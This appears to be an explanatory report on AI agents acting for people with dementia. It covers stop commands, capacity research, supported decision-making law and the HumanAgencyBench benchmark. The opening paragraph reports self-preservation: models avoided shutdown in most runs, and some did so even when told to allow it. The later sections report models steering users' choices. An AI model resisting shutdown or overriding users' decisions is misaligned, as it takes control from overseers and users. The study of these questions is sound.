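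Agents already sometimes disobey stop commands. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when they explained how to comply. Thorstad considers this weak evidence that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But the results do suggest that an agent needs clear instructions about what counts as a stop, which a confused person may not be able to give.

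The main objection to always obeying is that stopping an agent on a confused person's order can do harm. Carey and Everitt observe that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because the right behaviour may differ between them. If Marek, half asleep, halts his agent while it is moving patient records to a larger disk, he could leave the database unusable. If Joan forgets one evening what the internet bill is for and tells her agent to stop paying it, she will eventually lose the line her pendant uses.

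In these cases the caution condition fails, so the argument based on losses fails too. If halting halfway caused a loss of 20, it would be much worse on average than letting even the dangerous command run, which causes a loss of about 4.

The agent can avoid much of this harm by preparing to be stopped. It can copy the records before switching to the new disk, so that it can halt at any point without losing anything. Carey and Everitt say that shutdown should ideally end the agent's influence and return control responsibly to the user. If that user is barely awake, the agent should also page a second engineer. Joan's agent can stop the payment at once and, because the provider won't cut the line for a few weeks, wait until the next morning to explain what will happen to her pendant and ask whether she still wants to stop. It should not keep asking until she gives in, because then her decision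 would only have delayed the payment.

The wording of an instruction doesn't reliably show whether it is a stop. "Stop asking me before you pay" and "stop blocking that transfer" both allow the agent to do more, so it should treat them as authorisations. The second could send Joan's savings to a fraudster who has told her what to say. "Stop paying the internet bill" is harder to classify. The agent would do less, but Joan could lose her connection and have no way to call for help if she fell.

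## Do simpler choices help people with dementia decide?

Simpler explanations can help people with mild dementia understand a decision. There is much less evidence that they help people weigh it, and almost none that the resulting choices suit them better. Most of the research concerns consent to medical treatment or to taking part in a study, where a doctor needs to know whether a patient's consent is valid. It is therefore relevant to Joan's decisions rather than Marek's.

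### How researchers measure capacity

The best-known tool for assessing capacity is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool, which has versions for treatment and research decisions. The interviewer explains the illness, the proposed treatment and its risks, then scores the person's answers on four abilities. These are close to the abilities in English law's functional test, except that the law lists retaining information separately and the interview adds "appreciation", or accepting that the information applies to oneself.

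In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021) used the treatment version with 76 Japanese patients who faced a real decision about starting an anti-dementia drug. The table gives the patients' average scores and what each ability would involve if someone adapted the interview to Joan's bill.

| Ability | What Joan would have to do | Top score | Average in Kato and colleagues |
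|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Explain that the price has risen and what switching could disrupt | 6 | 3.5 |
| Appreciation | Accept that this is her bill and her alarm pendant | 4 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | Compare paying with switching and say what would follow from each | 8 | 3.7 |
| Expressing a choice | Say clearly which she wants | 2 | 1.8 |

Nearly everyone could state a choice. But participants averaged only 0.7 out of 2 on the part of the interview about the drug's benefits and risks, even though a psychiatrist had just explained them and the interviewer repeated the explanation for anyone who struggled. So if Joan replies promptly and clearly, her agent learns very little about whether she has understood.

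The tool has no pass mark. Its designers meant the scores to inform a clinician's judgment, and the results depend heavily on the threshold chosen. Kim and colleagues (2001), in *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, applied two sets of thresholds to the same 37 people with Alzheimer's disease. They found that 84% fell short on at least one ability under thresholds based on normal scores, compared with 62% under thresholds based on expert judgment.

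Understanding scores also depend partly on memory, because people earn points by repeating what they have just heard. A written list could raise the score by giving the person less to remember, without making the idea clearer. This would still help Joan, since she can keep the list in front of her while she decides.

### Trials of simpler explanations

The most encouraging result comes from Rubright, Sankar and colleagues (2010), in *A memory and organizational aid improves Alzheimer disease research consent capacity*. Interviewers visited people with Alzheimer's disease at home and asked them to consider joining an imaginary drug trial. Everyone went through the standard consent process, and a randomly chosen group also received a written summary of the main points. Sun, Matsuoka and Narumoto (2021), in *Decision-Making Support for People With Alzheimer's Disease*, report that the summary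 significantly improved understanding and slightly improved appreciation, but did not change reasoning or the ability to express a choice. Psychiatrists who read the interviews also judged more people capable of consenting in the group that received the summary. Difficulty understanding the information therefore seems to have been the main obstacle for some of them.

More elaborate aids have helped less. In 2007, Mittal and colleagues gave people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia, either a slideshow or an improved printed consent form. The two groups understood the information equally well. Scores were higher after someone explained it again aloud. Palmer and colleagues later found that multimedia tools made no significant difference either.

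*Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* (Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues, 2026) tested visual aids on 30 patients at a private practice in Düsseldorf. All of them heard the same information about the disease and a possible drug. The researchers also showed 14 of them, chosen at random, a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effect and the drug in its box. These patients averaged 4.85 out of 6 for understanding, compared with 5.27 for the 16 who saw no aids. Neither this difference nor the differences in the other three abilities were statistically significant.

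The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The aids could also hardly have raised scores, because the patients without them already had nearly full marks, including a perfect average for appreciation. Vossberg and colleagues suspect that the scan and the diagram were distracting or hard to follow. In a pilot, every patient who saw the aids had called them helpful, so Joan's agent shouldn't rely on her saying that a picture helps.

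An earlier German trial, EmMa, suggests the opposite. It used supports such as plain language and keyword lists. *Project DECIDE, part II* (Florack, Abele and colleagues, 2023) reports that understanding improved by about 0.58 standard deviations among the trial's 30 patients with Alzheimer's disease. In Düsseldorf, understanding was about 0.7 standard deviations lower with the aids, before adjusting for age, sex and education. Both comparisons involved 14 people with support and 16 without, and groups that small can easily differ by chance.

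### When a list of keywords is too long

Wied, Haberstroh and colleagues (2021), in *Supported Decision-Making in Persons With Dementia*, developed a simpler consent procedure for lumbar puncture, in which a doctor uses a needle to take fluid from around the spinal cord. They tried it on ten people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether the procedure works, but it does show how a simplification can go wrong.

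The first version had a single list of keywords covering the disease, the procedure and its risks. Patients kept searching for the right word and became overwhelmed. The team split the list into three, and the doctor gave patients one list at a time, taking it back before moving on. The team also added a break after each block of information, moved the conversation to a quiet room without a telephone, and usually postponed the signature so that patients could read the information again.

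Another change was that if a patient couldn't repeat the information, the doctor could prompt them with keywords from the expected response. This may help someone who knows the answer but can't find the word. It also gives away part of the answer, so a correct response is weaker evidence of understanding. Similarly, if an agent asks Joan "You do know the pendant might stop working, don't you?", she will probably say "yes" whether or not she understands.

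### Does it help to talk at home?

The German project DECIDE tested a different kind of support, which was interviewing people with dementia in their own homes. Its researchers expected them to reason better there because familiar surroundings might make them less anxious and make the task feel less complex. The interviews were about whether to write an advance directive, a set of instructions for medical care after a person loses capacity. Each participant had one interview at home and one at a memory clinic, in random order, so the researchers could compare how the same person reasoned in both places. Both interviews used plain language and keyword lists.

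The project's final report, Universität Siegen's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, gives preliminary results. The place made no detectable difference to reasoning (p = 0.877), and the other scores were also stable. But the team recruited 92 people, of whom 53 withdrew before the first interview and ten more dropped out later, leaving 29. The team had planned for 80, and even its more optimistic calculation required 48.

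Universität Siegen suggests that many participants already reasoned too well to improve. This can explain only part of the result, because the average score was 5.18 out of 8 and scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.22. The doctors were also unused to home visits, so they were working in unfamiliar surroundings. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that being at home makes a difference, but it gives no reason to assume that Joan decides well just because her agent reaches her at home.

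### Pictures, fewer options and a better hour

Talking Mats is a communication aid that uses picture cards to help people organise and express their thoughts. Sun and colleagues report that people with dementia and their carers felt happier and more connected when they used it, because each felt that the other was listening. This result concerns the conversation rather than the person's capacity to decide. Pictures also don't reliably help. In research on older people in general, Vossberg and colleagues cite one study in which illustrations confused participants and another that found visual aids effective.

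The case for offering fewer options rests mostly on inference. Sun and colleagues recommend simple options for people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease because poor memory makes complicated choices harder, but none of the trials above compared different numbers of options, such as two and six. Among healthy adults, a 2010 meta-analysis of 50 experiments by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues found that offering more options had almost no effect on average. People with dementia may well be more sensitive to the number of options, because they have to hold each one in mind while they consider the next.

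Even two options can be hard to compare. Kato and colleagues limited the choice to taking the drug or not, and mentioned only the more common and important benefits and risks, but patients averaged only 0.7 out of 2 when asked to compare the alternatives. Reducing six tariffs to "pay or switch" would give Joan less to read, but she would still have to weigh the £9 against the pendant.

There is also little direct evidence on time of day. Florack and colleagues list appointments between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. among the supports that work, but they planned to use those hours both at home and in the clinic, so DECIDE could not measure the benefit. Joan thinks most clearly in mid-morning, which is a better guide for her agent.

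Her mood may matter as much as the time of day. In the study by Kato and colleagues, patients with anxiety scored lower on every part of the interview. For understanding, they averaged 2.6 out of 6, compared with 3.8 for the others. The study can't show that anxiety caused the difference, since struggling to follow the interview may make people anxious. Still, the agent should avoid alarming her with a heading like "URGENT: payment overdue" when the bill isn't due for five days.

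### Is a better-understood choice a better choice?

Improving someone's understanding doesn't necessarily give them capacity. Florack and colleagues say that the supports in EmMa improved understanding but produced no clinically relevant improvement in overall capacity, and they describe earlier research on support for people with Alzheimer's disease in the same way. That is too strong as a general conclusion, because the written summary tested by Rubright and colleagues did lead psychiatrists to judge more people capable. But that is only one favourable trial, and the summary didn't improve reasoning. Athanasiadi (2025) concludes more cautiously that there is still no clear evidence that plain language and keyword lists are effective.

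A person with capacity can also make a choice that doesn't fit what they care about, and none of these trials tested for this. The MacArthur interview comes closest because it assesses whether a choice follows from the person's own explanation, but someone can give a consistent explanation based on a summary that left out what mattered most to them. Researchers could test the fit by asking people what they value before presenting the options, then seeing whether simplification brings their choices closer to those values. This test would assume that their values have stayed the same, which may not be true of people with dementia.

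Athanasiadi describes a trial, now recruiting 150 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, that partly addresses this question. It will measure patients' autonomy and whether the relative or friend they have chosen to decide for them knows their preferences. That knowledge would be useful later, but it would not show that the patient's own choice fits those preferences. A separate part of the project is developing personalised chatbots to help older people think about end-of-life care, and may provide evidence on software in this role.

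In experiments with gambling games, researchers can tell which choices are better because the odds are known. Sun and colleagues describe one in which people with mild Alzheimer's disease made fewer risky choices when they were told explicitly how risky their last choice was. Similarly, after Joan chooses to switch, her agent could tell her what will happen to her pendant before making the switch. But in the game less risky choices were better, while Joan may reasonably accept a risk to save £108 a year.

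### Whoever writes the summary steers the choice

The Düsseldorf aids show how easily this happens. The scan showed the damage the disease does, the diagram showed what the drug could do about it, and the box let the patient hold the drug. No comparable aid represented refusing it. The MacArthur interview would not have detected any push towards the drug, because it scores how clearly someone expresses a choice, whichever choice it is.

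Advice steers people more openly. Sun and colleagues cite research on healthy people in which explicit advice improved risky decisions more than other kinds of help did, especially for people with weak working memory. In a brain-imaging study of financial choices, most regions responded less when an expert's advice was available, which suggests that people let the expert do some of the valuing for them. So the most effective support in these experiments may work partly by replacing the person's judgment. That is fine when the goal is to win a game, but it would defeat part of the purpose of asking Joan.

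Healthy people are well known to choose differently depending on how options are worded. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, 22% did.

There is little direct evidence on whether dementia makes people even more suggestible, and the related findings are mixed. Sun and colleagues mention an experiment on choosing between rewards now or later, in which the information provided influenced patients with Alzheimer's disease less than it did healthy people. They also report that older people whose financial decision-making has declined are more vulnerable to exploitation. Someone who doesn't take in the numbers may be easily swayed by a friendly tone even when a better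 price has little effect. Wied and colleagues discussed framing and oversimplification as dangers of their procedure but didn't measure either.

Their "priority cards" offer a partial remedy. Each printed card states one benefit or risk, and the patient sorts the cards by importance. The researcher writes any other reasons the patient gives on blank cards. The team still chooses what goes on the printed cards, but a blank one would let Joan add the helpline.

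### What Joan loses if nobody asks

Asking fewer questions may also do harm. Sun and colleagues report that people with dementia who make everyday decisions tend to have greater well-being and a better quality of life. The link may run in both directions, since people who are well have more energy for decisions and their families trust them with more. The finding is a reason not to treat the agent's questions to Joan purely as a burden to reduce, though it doesn't show that each extra question would make her happier.

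People in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease tend to prefer making decisions together with a carer, which can mean anything between doing everything alone and handing everything over. Sun and colleagues warn that carers don't always make the best judgements and can deprive someone of the chance to decide. An agent could deprive Joan of more of these chances than a carer would, because it can pay a bill in seconds without her knowing there was anything to discuss. An agent that pays ten normal bills without asking might still ask her each month whether she wants to keep one of the things she pays for, such as the £6 magazine.

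### One request, before and after

Suppose Joan's agent turns her provider's letter into an ordinary approval prompt:

> Your broadband contract renews on the 14th at £41 a month, up from £32. Six other tariffs are available, with minimum terms of 12 to 24 months. Changing supplier may affect other services on the line. Would you like to approve the payment, decline it, or choose another tariff?

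The prompt is accurate, but it asks Joan to do a subtraction, keep three courses of action in mind and realise that "other services" means her pendant. A simpler version, sent at ten in the morning, could read:

> Your internet bill has gone up by £9 a month, from £32 to £41.
>
> You can stay with the same company and pay £41. Or I can look for a cheaper company. If you change company, your alarm pendant might stop working for a while.
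>
> Would you like to stay, or shall I look? You can also ask me something, or talk to your daughter first.
>
> If you don't answer by the 13th, I will pay the £41 this time and ask you again.

In the second version, which is no shorter than the first, the agent does the arithmetic, names the pendant and explains what happens if Joan doesn't answer. If she chooses to look for a cheaper company, the agent can ask her to say in her own words what might happen to the pendant, and explain it again if she can't. The agent doesn't need to check this if she stays with her current company, because the pendant will keep working.

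This version also steers Joan. It leaves out the six tariffs, one of which might have suited her. It opens with the £9, which favours switching, and ends with the warning about the pendant, which favours staying. Adding "you like their helpline" would remind her of something she values, but would also push her towards staying. The agent can reduce the steering by keeping the full letter one tap away and by asking what matters to her before it offers any options. It could also change the order of the options from one bill to the next. If Joan usually picks whichever comes first, her answers reflect the layout more than her wishes, and the agent should find another way to ask.

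None of the trials tested decisions about bills. Medical consent relies mostly on language, whereas managing money also needs arithmetic and practical skills, which can start to decline before dementia develops. A keyword list that helps someone follow a doctor's explanation may do little to help a person who can no longer tell whether £41 is a lot to pay for the internet.

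## What does supported decision-making law ask of a helper?

Supported decision-making means helping a person make and express their own decision, whereas in substitute decision-making someone else decides for them. Under laws on support, a helper should generally explain the choice, find out what the person wants and help carry out the decision, without making it or profiting from it. Joan's agent could do much of this. But the Irish and Texan laws described below allow only a human to be the helper, and an agent whose developer profits from what Joan buys would struggle to meet a helper's duty of loyalty.

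### Legal capacity for everyone

The main international rule is Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all areas of life, and it obliges states to give them access to the support they may need to use it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the Convention, interprets the article in *General comment No. 1 (2014)*. Its interpretation is influential but doesn't bind states.

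The Committee distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to act on them with legal effect. Someone who can own a house but cannot make a legally valid sale of it has only the first part. In the Committee's view, everyone has full legal capacity, and a lack of mental capacity never justifies removing any of it.

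States must abolish guardianship and other forms of substitute decision-making, not just offer support alongside them. If nobody can work out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, whoever acts for them must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. Suppose a stroke left Joan unable to communicate. A helper thinking only of her best interests might move her to the cheapest reliable internet provider, while a helper interpreting her will and preferences would keep the one whose helpline she liked.

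Support can come from a trusted friend, an advocate, or a bank that explains its accounts in plain language. It should cost little or nothing, and the person must be able to refuse it or end it at any time. Outsiders need a way to check who the supporter is and to challenge them if they ignore the person's wishes. People should not have to fail a capacity test to get help, so on this view Joan's agent should offer its plain-language version to any user who wants it. Another aim is to help people who wish to build their skills do so, so that they need less support later. Joan's disease makes that unlikely, but an agent that silently took over her bills would still work against that aim.

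The Committee also wants protection from undue influence, which it identifies by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between the supporter and the person being supported. This protection must still leave people free to take risks and make mistakes. That freedom covers Joan's poor-value internet contract, but it doesn't allow Marek to take risks with other people's medical records.

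### Should the law test capacity at all?

Many countries, including England and Ireland, still test capacity. The UN Committee objects that states apply the functional test to disabled people in a discriminatory way. It also objects that states deny a basic right to anyone who fails the test, on the presumption that assessors can measure the inner workings of the mind.

The charge of discrimination has some merit in England. Under section 2 of the Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes the inability to decide. Joan might therefore lose the right to sign a mortgage contract she can't follow, while a healthy person with the same confusion may still sign it. Ireland's test has no such condition, though assessors presumably still test disabled people far more often than others. Evidence also supports the objection about measurement.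 Kim and colleagues found that the number of people with Alzheimer's disease who fell short depended heavily on the thresholds.

The best argument for keeping a capacity test is that somebody must sometimes act for a person who can't decide, whether or not the law has a test. Suppose Joan, delirious from an infection, wants to send her savings to a stranger. If a helper refuses on the grounds that she doesn't really want this, the helper has judged that her words don't express her will. That is very close to finding that she lacks capacity, but with fewer rules about who decides and on what evidence. A test also protects the people who pass it. Once Joan has shown that she can weigh the £9 against the trouble of switching, nobody may overrule her because they think her choice is foolish.

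Defenders of capacity tests can also point to the wording of Article 12, which requires measures relating to the exercise of legal capacity to be proportionate, to last for the shortest time possible and to undergo regular independent review. These limits would be odd if the article allowed only support that the person could end at will. When Canada and Australia joined the Convention, both declared that they understood it to permit substitute decision-making. The Committee still holds to its 2014 interpretation and relied on it again in a 2025 recommendation to North Korea (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

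Some protections avoid the dispute because they apply to everyone. The Committee accepts that states may restrict legal capacity on grounds such as bankruptcy, if they treat everyone alike. Similarly, an agent could hold any large first payment to a new recipient for a day, for every user. That would give Joan some protection from a fraudster without anyone having to assess her capacity. But if her delirium lasted a week and she kept insisting, somebody would have to decide whether the agent should obey her. Having rules about evidence and review for that decision seems better than having none.

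### The five principles in English law

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 opens with five principles:

1. Assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that they lack it.
2. Do not treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed.
3. Do not treat a person as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise.
4. Anything done for a person who lacks capacity must be in their best interests.
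5. Before acting, consider whether something less restrictive of their rights and freedom would serve the purpose as well.

These principles are a reasonable guide for Joan's agent, although Parliament wrote them for people. The presumption of capacity means that the agent should not start deciding for her just because it finds a letter from a memory clinic in her inbox. It also has to try to help her decide first. The Act's explanatory notes give the examples of putting the person in comfortable surroundings and bringing in an expert to help them express their views. For Joan, the practicable steps would include asking her mid-morning and explaining briefly, as already described, and trying again the next day if she seems muddled.

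The best-interests test is less paternalistic than its name suggests. Section 4 of the Act requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and to consult the people who care for them where practicable. Joan's fondness for the helpline would therefore count as one factor among several, but a decision-maker could conclude that the savings outweighed it. Under the UN Committee's approach, her preference would take priority.

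The last principle is useful when Joan can't decide and the agent can't wait. The agent could pay £41 for one month or sign her up to a cheaper provider for 24 months. Paying for the month is more expensive but less restrictive, because she can still choose a provider when she is thinking more clearly.

### Three tiers in Ireland and one agreement in Texas

Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015; current text from the Law Reform Commission), most of which took effect in April 2023, turns support into a set of formal roles. Helpers must give effect to the person's past and present will and preferences as far as practicable. Family Carers Ireland's *Briefing session* describes this duty as replacing the best-interests standard. The Act does not go as far as the UN Committee wants, because it still contains a functional test of capacity and lets a court appoint someone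 to decide for a person who fails it.

In 2015, the Texas Legislature passed the *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act*, making Texas the first US state to pass a law on supported decision-making agreements. The act provides for only one kind of helper, called a supporter.

| Helper | Who appoints them | Who decides | Some of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish decision-making assistant | The person, by written agreement | The person | Either side can end it at any time; anyone can complain to a public official |
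| Irish co-decision-maker | The person, by a witnessed and registered agreement | Both, jointly | Must be a trusted relative or friend; receives no pay; close family get notice |
| Irish decision-making representative | The Circuit Court | The representative | Can make only the decisions named in the court's order |
| Texas supporter | The person, before two witnesses or a notary | The person | Must be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest; the agreement ends if the state finds abuse |

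Under Irish law, a decision-making assistant obtains the relevant information, explains it, finds out what the person wants, helps them make and express the decision, and tries to make sure that others carry it out. The assistant must not make the decision, which the law treats as entirely the person's own.

A co-decision-maker has more power, but must still go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm to that person or someone else is reasonably foreseeable. If Joan lived in Ireland and her daughter held this role, the daughter would have to accept the expensive provider. But if Joan often fell and had no other way to call for help, her daughter could refuse to help cancel the line that the alarm pendant uses.

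A co-decision-maker is for someone who can't make a decision alone but can make it with this support. The helper must tell the authorities if the person's capacity falls too low for the arrangement or recovers enough to make it unnecessary. In *Co-decision-making in the assisted decision-making (Capacity) Act 2015*, O'Keeffe (2025), a geriatrician in Galway, calls the concept new and challenging and says the capacity test that professionals must apply is complex.

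Irish law guards against undue influence mainly by excluding risky helpers and punishing abuse. Someone who has committed an offence against a person can't become that person's assistant or co-decision-maker. Neither can the owner or staff of the care home where the person lives, unless they are close family. Anyone who uses fraud, coercion or undue influence to obtain an assistance agreement faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €50,000. The offence includes making someone's place in a care home depend on signing.

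The Texan agreement is much easier to set up. On a short form, the person marks whether they want help with food, clothing and shelter, with their health, or with money. There is no register or court hearing, and witnesses can be as young as 14. Anyone who receives a copy must rely on it, and anyone who knows of the agreement and has cause to suspect abuse must report it. This simplicity makes the agreement usable, but it relies largely on bank clerks, doctors and neighbours to notice abuse. The law also covers only adults who do not count as incapacitated for guardianship purposes, so it may stop helping someone like Joan when she needs more support.

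### Evaluations of supported decision-making

There is little good evidence on how well these arrangements work. In 2013, Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell reviewed the research and found almost nothing on how people make supported decisions in practice, or on whether the results are better than under guardianship. They warned that a supporter might manipulate the person without anyone finding out.

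Small pilots since then have been encouraging. In a Massachusetts pilot, nine adults, mostly with intellectual disabilities, chose their own supporters. Evaluators found no sign of abuse and reported that the adults became more confident. Christine Bigby and colleagues reviewed several Australian pilots in 2017 and also found benefits, but organisers struggled to find supporters for isolated people. We can't tell from the pilots how often undue influence happens in ordinary use, because volunteers with trusted supporters and evaluators watching are probably the people least at risk of it. The pilots also focused mainly on people with lifelong disabilities. For dementia, the closest evidence comes from the trials of simplified information, which tested only one part of a supporter's job.

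Ireland's law provided for an official review of the public service that oversees decision supporters. According to gov.ie's *Review of the statutory role of Director of the Decision Support Service*, the review covers the Director's effectiveness and powers. It was not designed to find out whether people's decisions now reflect what they want.

### Consent and objection without capacity

A person who fails the functional test may still have a clear view about their situation, and the UK Supreme Court gave such views much more weight on 2 June 2026 ([2026] UKSC 16). The case concerned people who lack the capacity to decide where they live and how others care for them. If their care amounts to a deprivation of liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, someone must formally authorise it and the person can challenge it in court.

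Under the court's 2014 decision in *Cheshire West*, people were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave, whether or not they were happy. Seven judges have since unanimously overruled that decision. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) explains that assessors must now consider many factors, including the type, length, effect and purpose of the restrictions and how much the setting differs from a prison cell.

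Whether the person consents is a powerful factor, and they can consent validly without having capacity under the Mental Capacity Act. They need to be aware of their surroundings, have a basic understanding of their living circumstances, and show that they accept them. The court reconsidered the situation of MEG, a young woman from the 2014 case who lived in a small NHS home. It found that she was happy enough there to have consented, even though she had outbursts and took tranquillisers. The purpose of the drugs was not to stop her forming a view, and they did not seem to have had that effect.

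If a person objects, and their circumstances otherwise look like detention, the usual conclusion is that they are deprived of their liberty. The confinement then needs authorisation, which they can oppose but cannot veto. If there is serious doubt about the person's attitude to the confinement, nobody may infer consent.

Three charities that took part in the case, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". According to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*, they said it removes independent checks, advocacy and automatic access to legal aid, which makes abuse behind closed doors easier to miss. In court, they had stressed that it can be hard to tell what some disabled people want. The judges replied that this was no reason to ignore people who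 can express a view, and that other laws protect those in care.

The judges have a good point about respect. It would be strange to value Joan's opinion of her internet provider but not of her home. The charities' worry remains, though, because an outside reviewer is often the person who discovers that a quiet resident is frightened or sedated. Under the new test, the people running the home may be the first to judge whether a resident is content, and if they are wrong, the reviewer may never come.

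Government guidance published two weeks later, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), is meant to reduce this risk. It tells staff not to assume that compliance means consent, and to ask how they know what the person understands and wants. Pushing a carer away or trying to leave can count as an objection. Staff should also look out for fear, pressure and a wish not to be a burden. If someone seems content on some days but not others, the home should refer the case to the local authority or the Court of Protection.

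Courts are still working out the consequences. *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence of deprivation* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports a case in which the court gave heavy weight to a person's objections, but it raises questions about how judges reach these decisions. *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes a case about twin sisters and how the right to private life protects people who are not deprived of their liberty.

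The ruling is about confinement, so Joan's contentment with her agent would not authorise it to spend her money. The ruling could apply to her more directly if she later needed close care. The judgment, as quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, includes electronic monitoring among the restrictive measures that a care plan can involve, even at home. If the agent reported Joan's movements or controlled her front door, a court might have to assess it as one of those restrictions.

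By analogy, the ruling also suggests how the agent should interpret Joan's everyday responses. If she taps "approve" on everything, she may only be complying. If she cancels the same payment three times without being able to say why, the agent should stop and ask a person to look into it instead of explaining the payment again.

### Could an agent be Joan's supporter?

Software can't currently hold any of these legal roles. A Texan supporter must be an adult, an Irish assistant must be a person aged 18 or over, and an Irish co-decision-maker must also be a relative or friend. But an agent can do much of what an assistant does. It can find the bill, explain the increase, ask Joan what she wants and send her answer to the provider. It can do this at ten every morning without losing patience, though it would be worse than her daughter at noticing from Joan's face that she was only being polite.

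The duty of loyalty is harder to meet. In Texas, a supporter must act "loyally and without self-interest" and avoid conflicts of interest. If a provider paid Joan's daughter £30 for persuading Joan to switch, the daughter would breach that duty. An agent's developer would have the same conflict if it took a commission on the switch. Telling Joan about the commission would be a weak remedy, because she might not understand how it affects the advice. It would be safer for the developer not to take such payments.

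The subscription creates another conflict, since the developer profits if Joan keeps the agent. Under a Texas rule, when a supporter is also the best person to provide a paid service, the disabled adult can name someone else to help plan that service. Joan's agent should likewise let her and someone independent decide whether she still needs it.

The ban on deciding for the person would also limit the agent. If Joan told it, while she had capacity, to pay her ten usual bills, it is carrying out her decision each month. But if it picks a new provider because she didn't reply, it is deciding for her, which an Irish assistant could not do. Whether the agent is carrying out her decision or making its own depends on what she decided, so it should keep her original instruction where she and her daughter can read it.

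Under Irish law, helpers must not seek personal information that they don't reasonably need for the decision, or use the information they obtain for any other purpose. An agent with access to Joan's whole inbox can see far more than her internet bill. If its developer used her confused replies to target advertising or train a new model, that would plainly be another purpose.

The largest gap in applying these laws to AI agents is enforcement. In Ireland, a court can remove a decision-making assistant after a complaint, and a person who obtains the role by coercion can go to prison. These penalties would do little to deter a program, so the duties would have to fall on the developer or on a human who uses the agent. For example, the agent could draft explanations and track deadlines, while Joan's daughter, as the supporter, could check the agent's wording. This would work less well for people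 with no family or friends, who may need an agent most but have nobody to check it.

### Do AI assistants leave decisions to users?

One test of AI models roughly parallels the Irish ban on deciding for the person. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to measure six behaviours that they expected to support people's control over their own lives, using 500 simulated requests for each. In one part, "Defer Important Decisions", a user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says that they will act on the answer. The models consistently left the decision to the user in early trials, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress.

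Another AI model graded each answer by deducting points for faults. The average mark across the 25 models was 39.2%, which is not the share of decisions they left to the user. By developer, the average marks were 59.5% for Anthropic, 42.5% for Google, 30.3% for Meta, 26.1% for OpenAI and 17.8% for xAI. A typical answer expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

A supporter who makes a recommendation does not necessarily breach their duties. An Irish co-decision-maker, for example, must advise the person and discuss the likely outcomes. But someone who finds it hard to compare options may simply adopt the recommendation, and then it makes little difference that the supporter hesitated before giving it.

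Another part of the benchmark is closer to Joan's situation. The user has an unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and must choose between following it and gaining a conventional benefit such as money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the conventional benefit. Anthropic's models did best at leaving decisions to users but worst here, scoring 25.1% against an average of 42.1%. So a model can leave the decision to Joan and still talk her out of paying £9 more a month for a helpline she likes.

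These results are weak evidence of how Joan's agent would behave now, because the models date from 2025 or earlier. The simulated users sent one message each, in English, and the models gave advice without acting on it. People also disagree about what good answers look like. When 468 human raters marked a sample, the AI grader's agreement with their average was only moderate, though higher than individual raters' agreement with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a target. A more relevant test for a supporter would run over several conversations with people who have dementia and check whether their final choices followed from the values they had expressed at the start.

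## Whose decision counts when capacity comes and goes?

Some people can make a decision on Thursday that they couldn't make on Monday. Under English law, the test is whether they are able to decide when the decision has to be made, so a helper should wait for a better moment if the decision can wait. That doesn't work for decisions that come up every day. For those, judges have often treated the person as unable to decide throughout, which is workable for carers but stops the person from deciding even on good days. Joan's agent could avoid some of that loss by asking her questions whenever she is able to answer them.

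### Waiting for a better moment

Under section 2 of the Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity only if they are unable to decide "at the material time". The Supreme Court held in 2021 that this means the time when the specific decision needs to be made. In *Lancashire County Council v BC & Anor*, Poole (2026) says one way to handle fluctuation is to wait for the best time, perhaps when the person has slept well, has taken their medication or has a trusted carer with them.

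Waiting until the patient is lucid works for a planned operation. If a patient who needs a new hip is delirious on Monday and clear-headed on Thursday, the surgeon can explain the operation and get an answer on Thursday. One lucid hour is enough, and the delay does little harm. But someone with diabetes has to decide several times a day what to eat, whether to test their blood and whether to accept insulin, and they can't put those decisions off until they are clear-headed.

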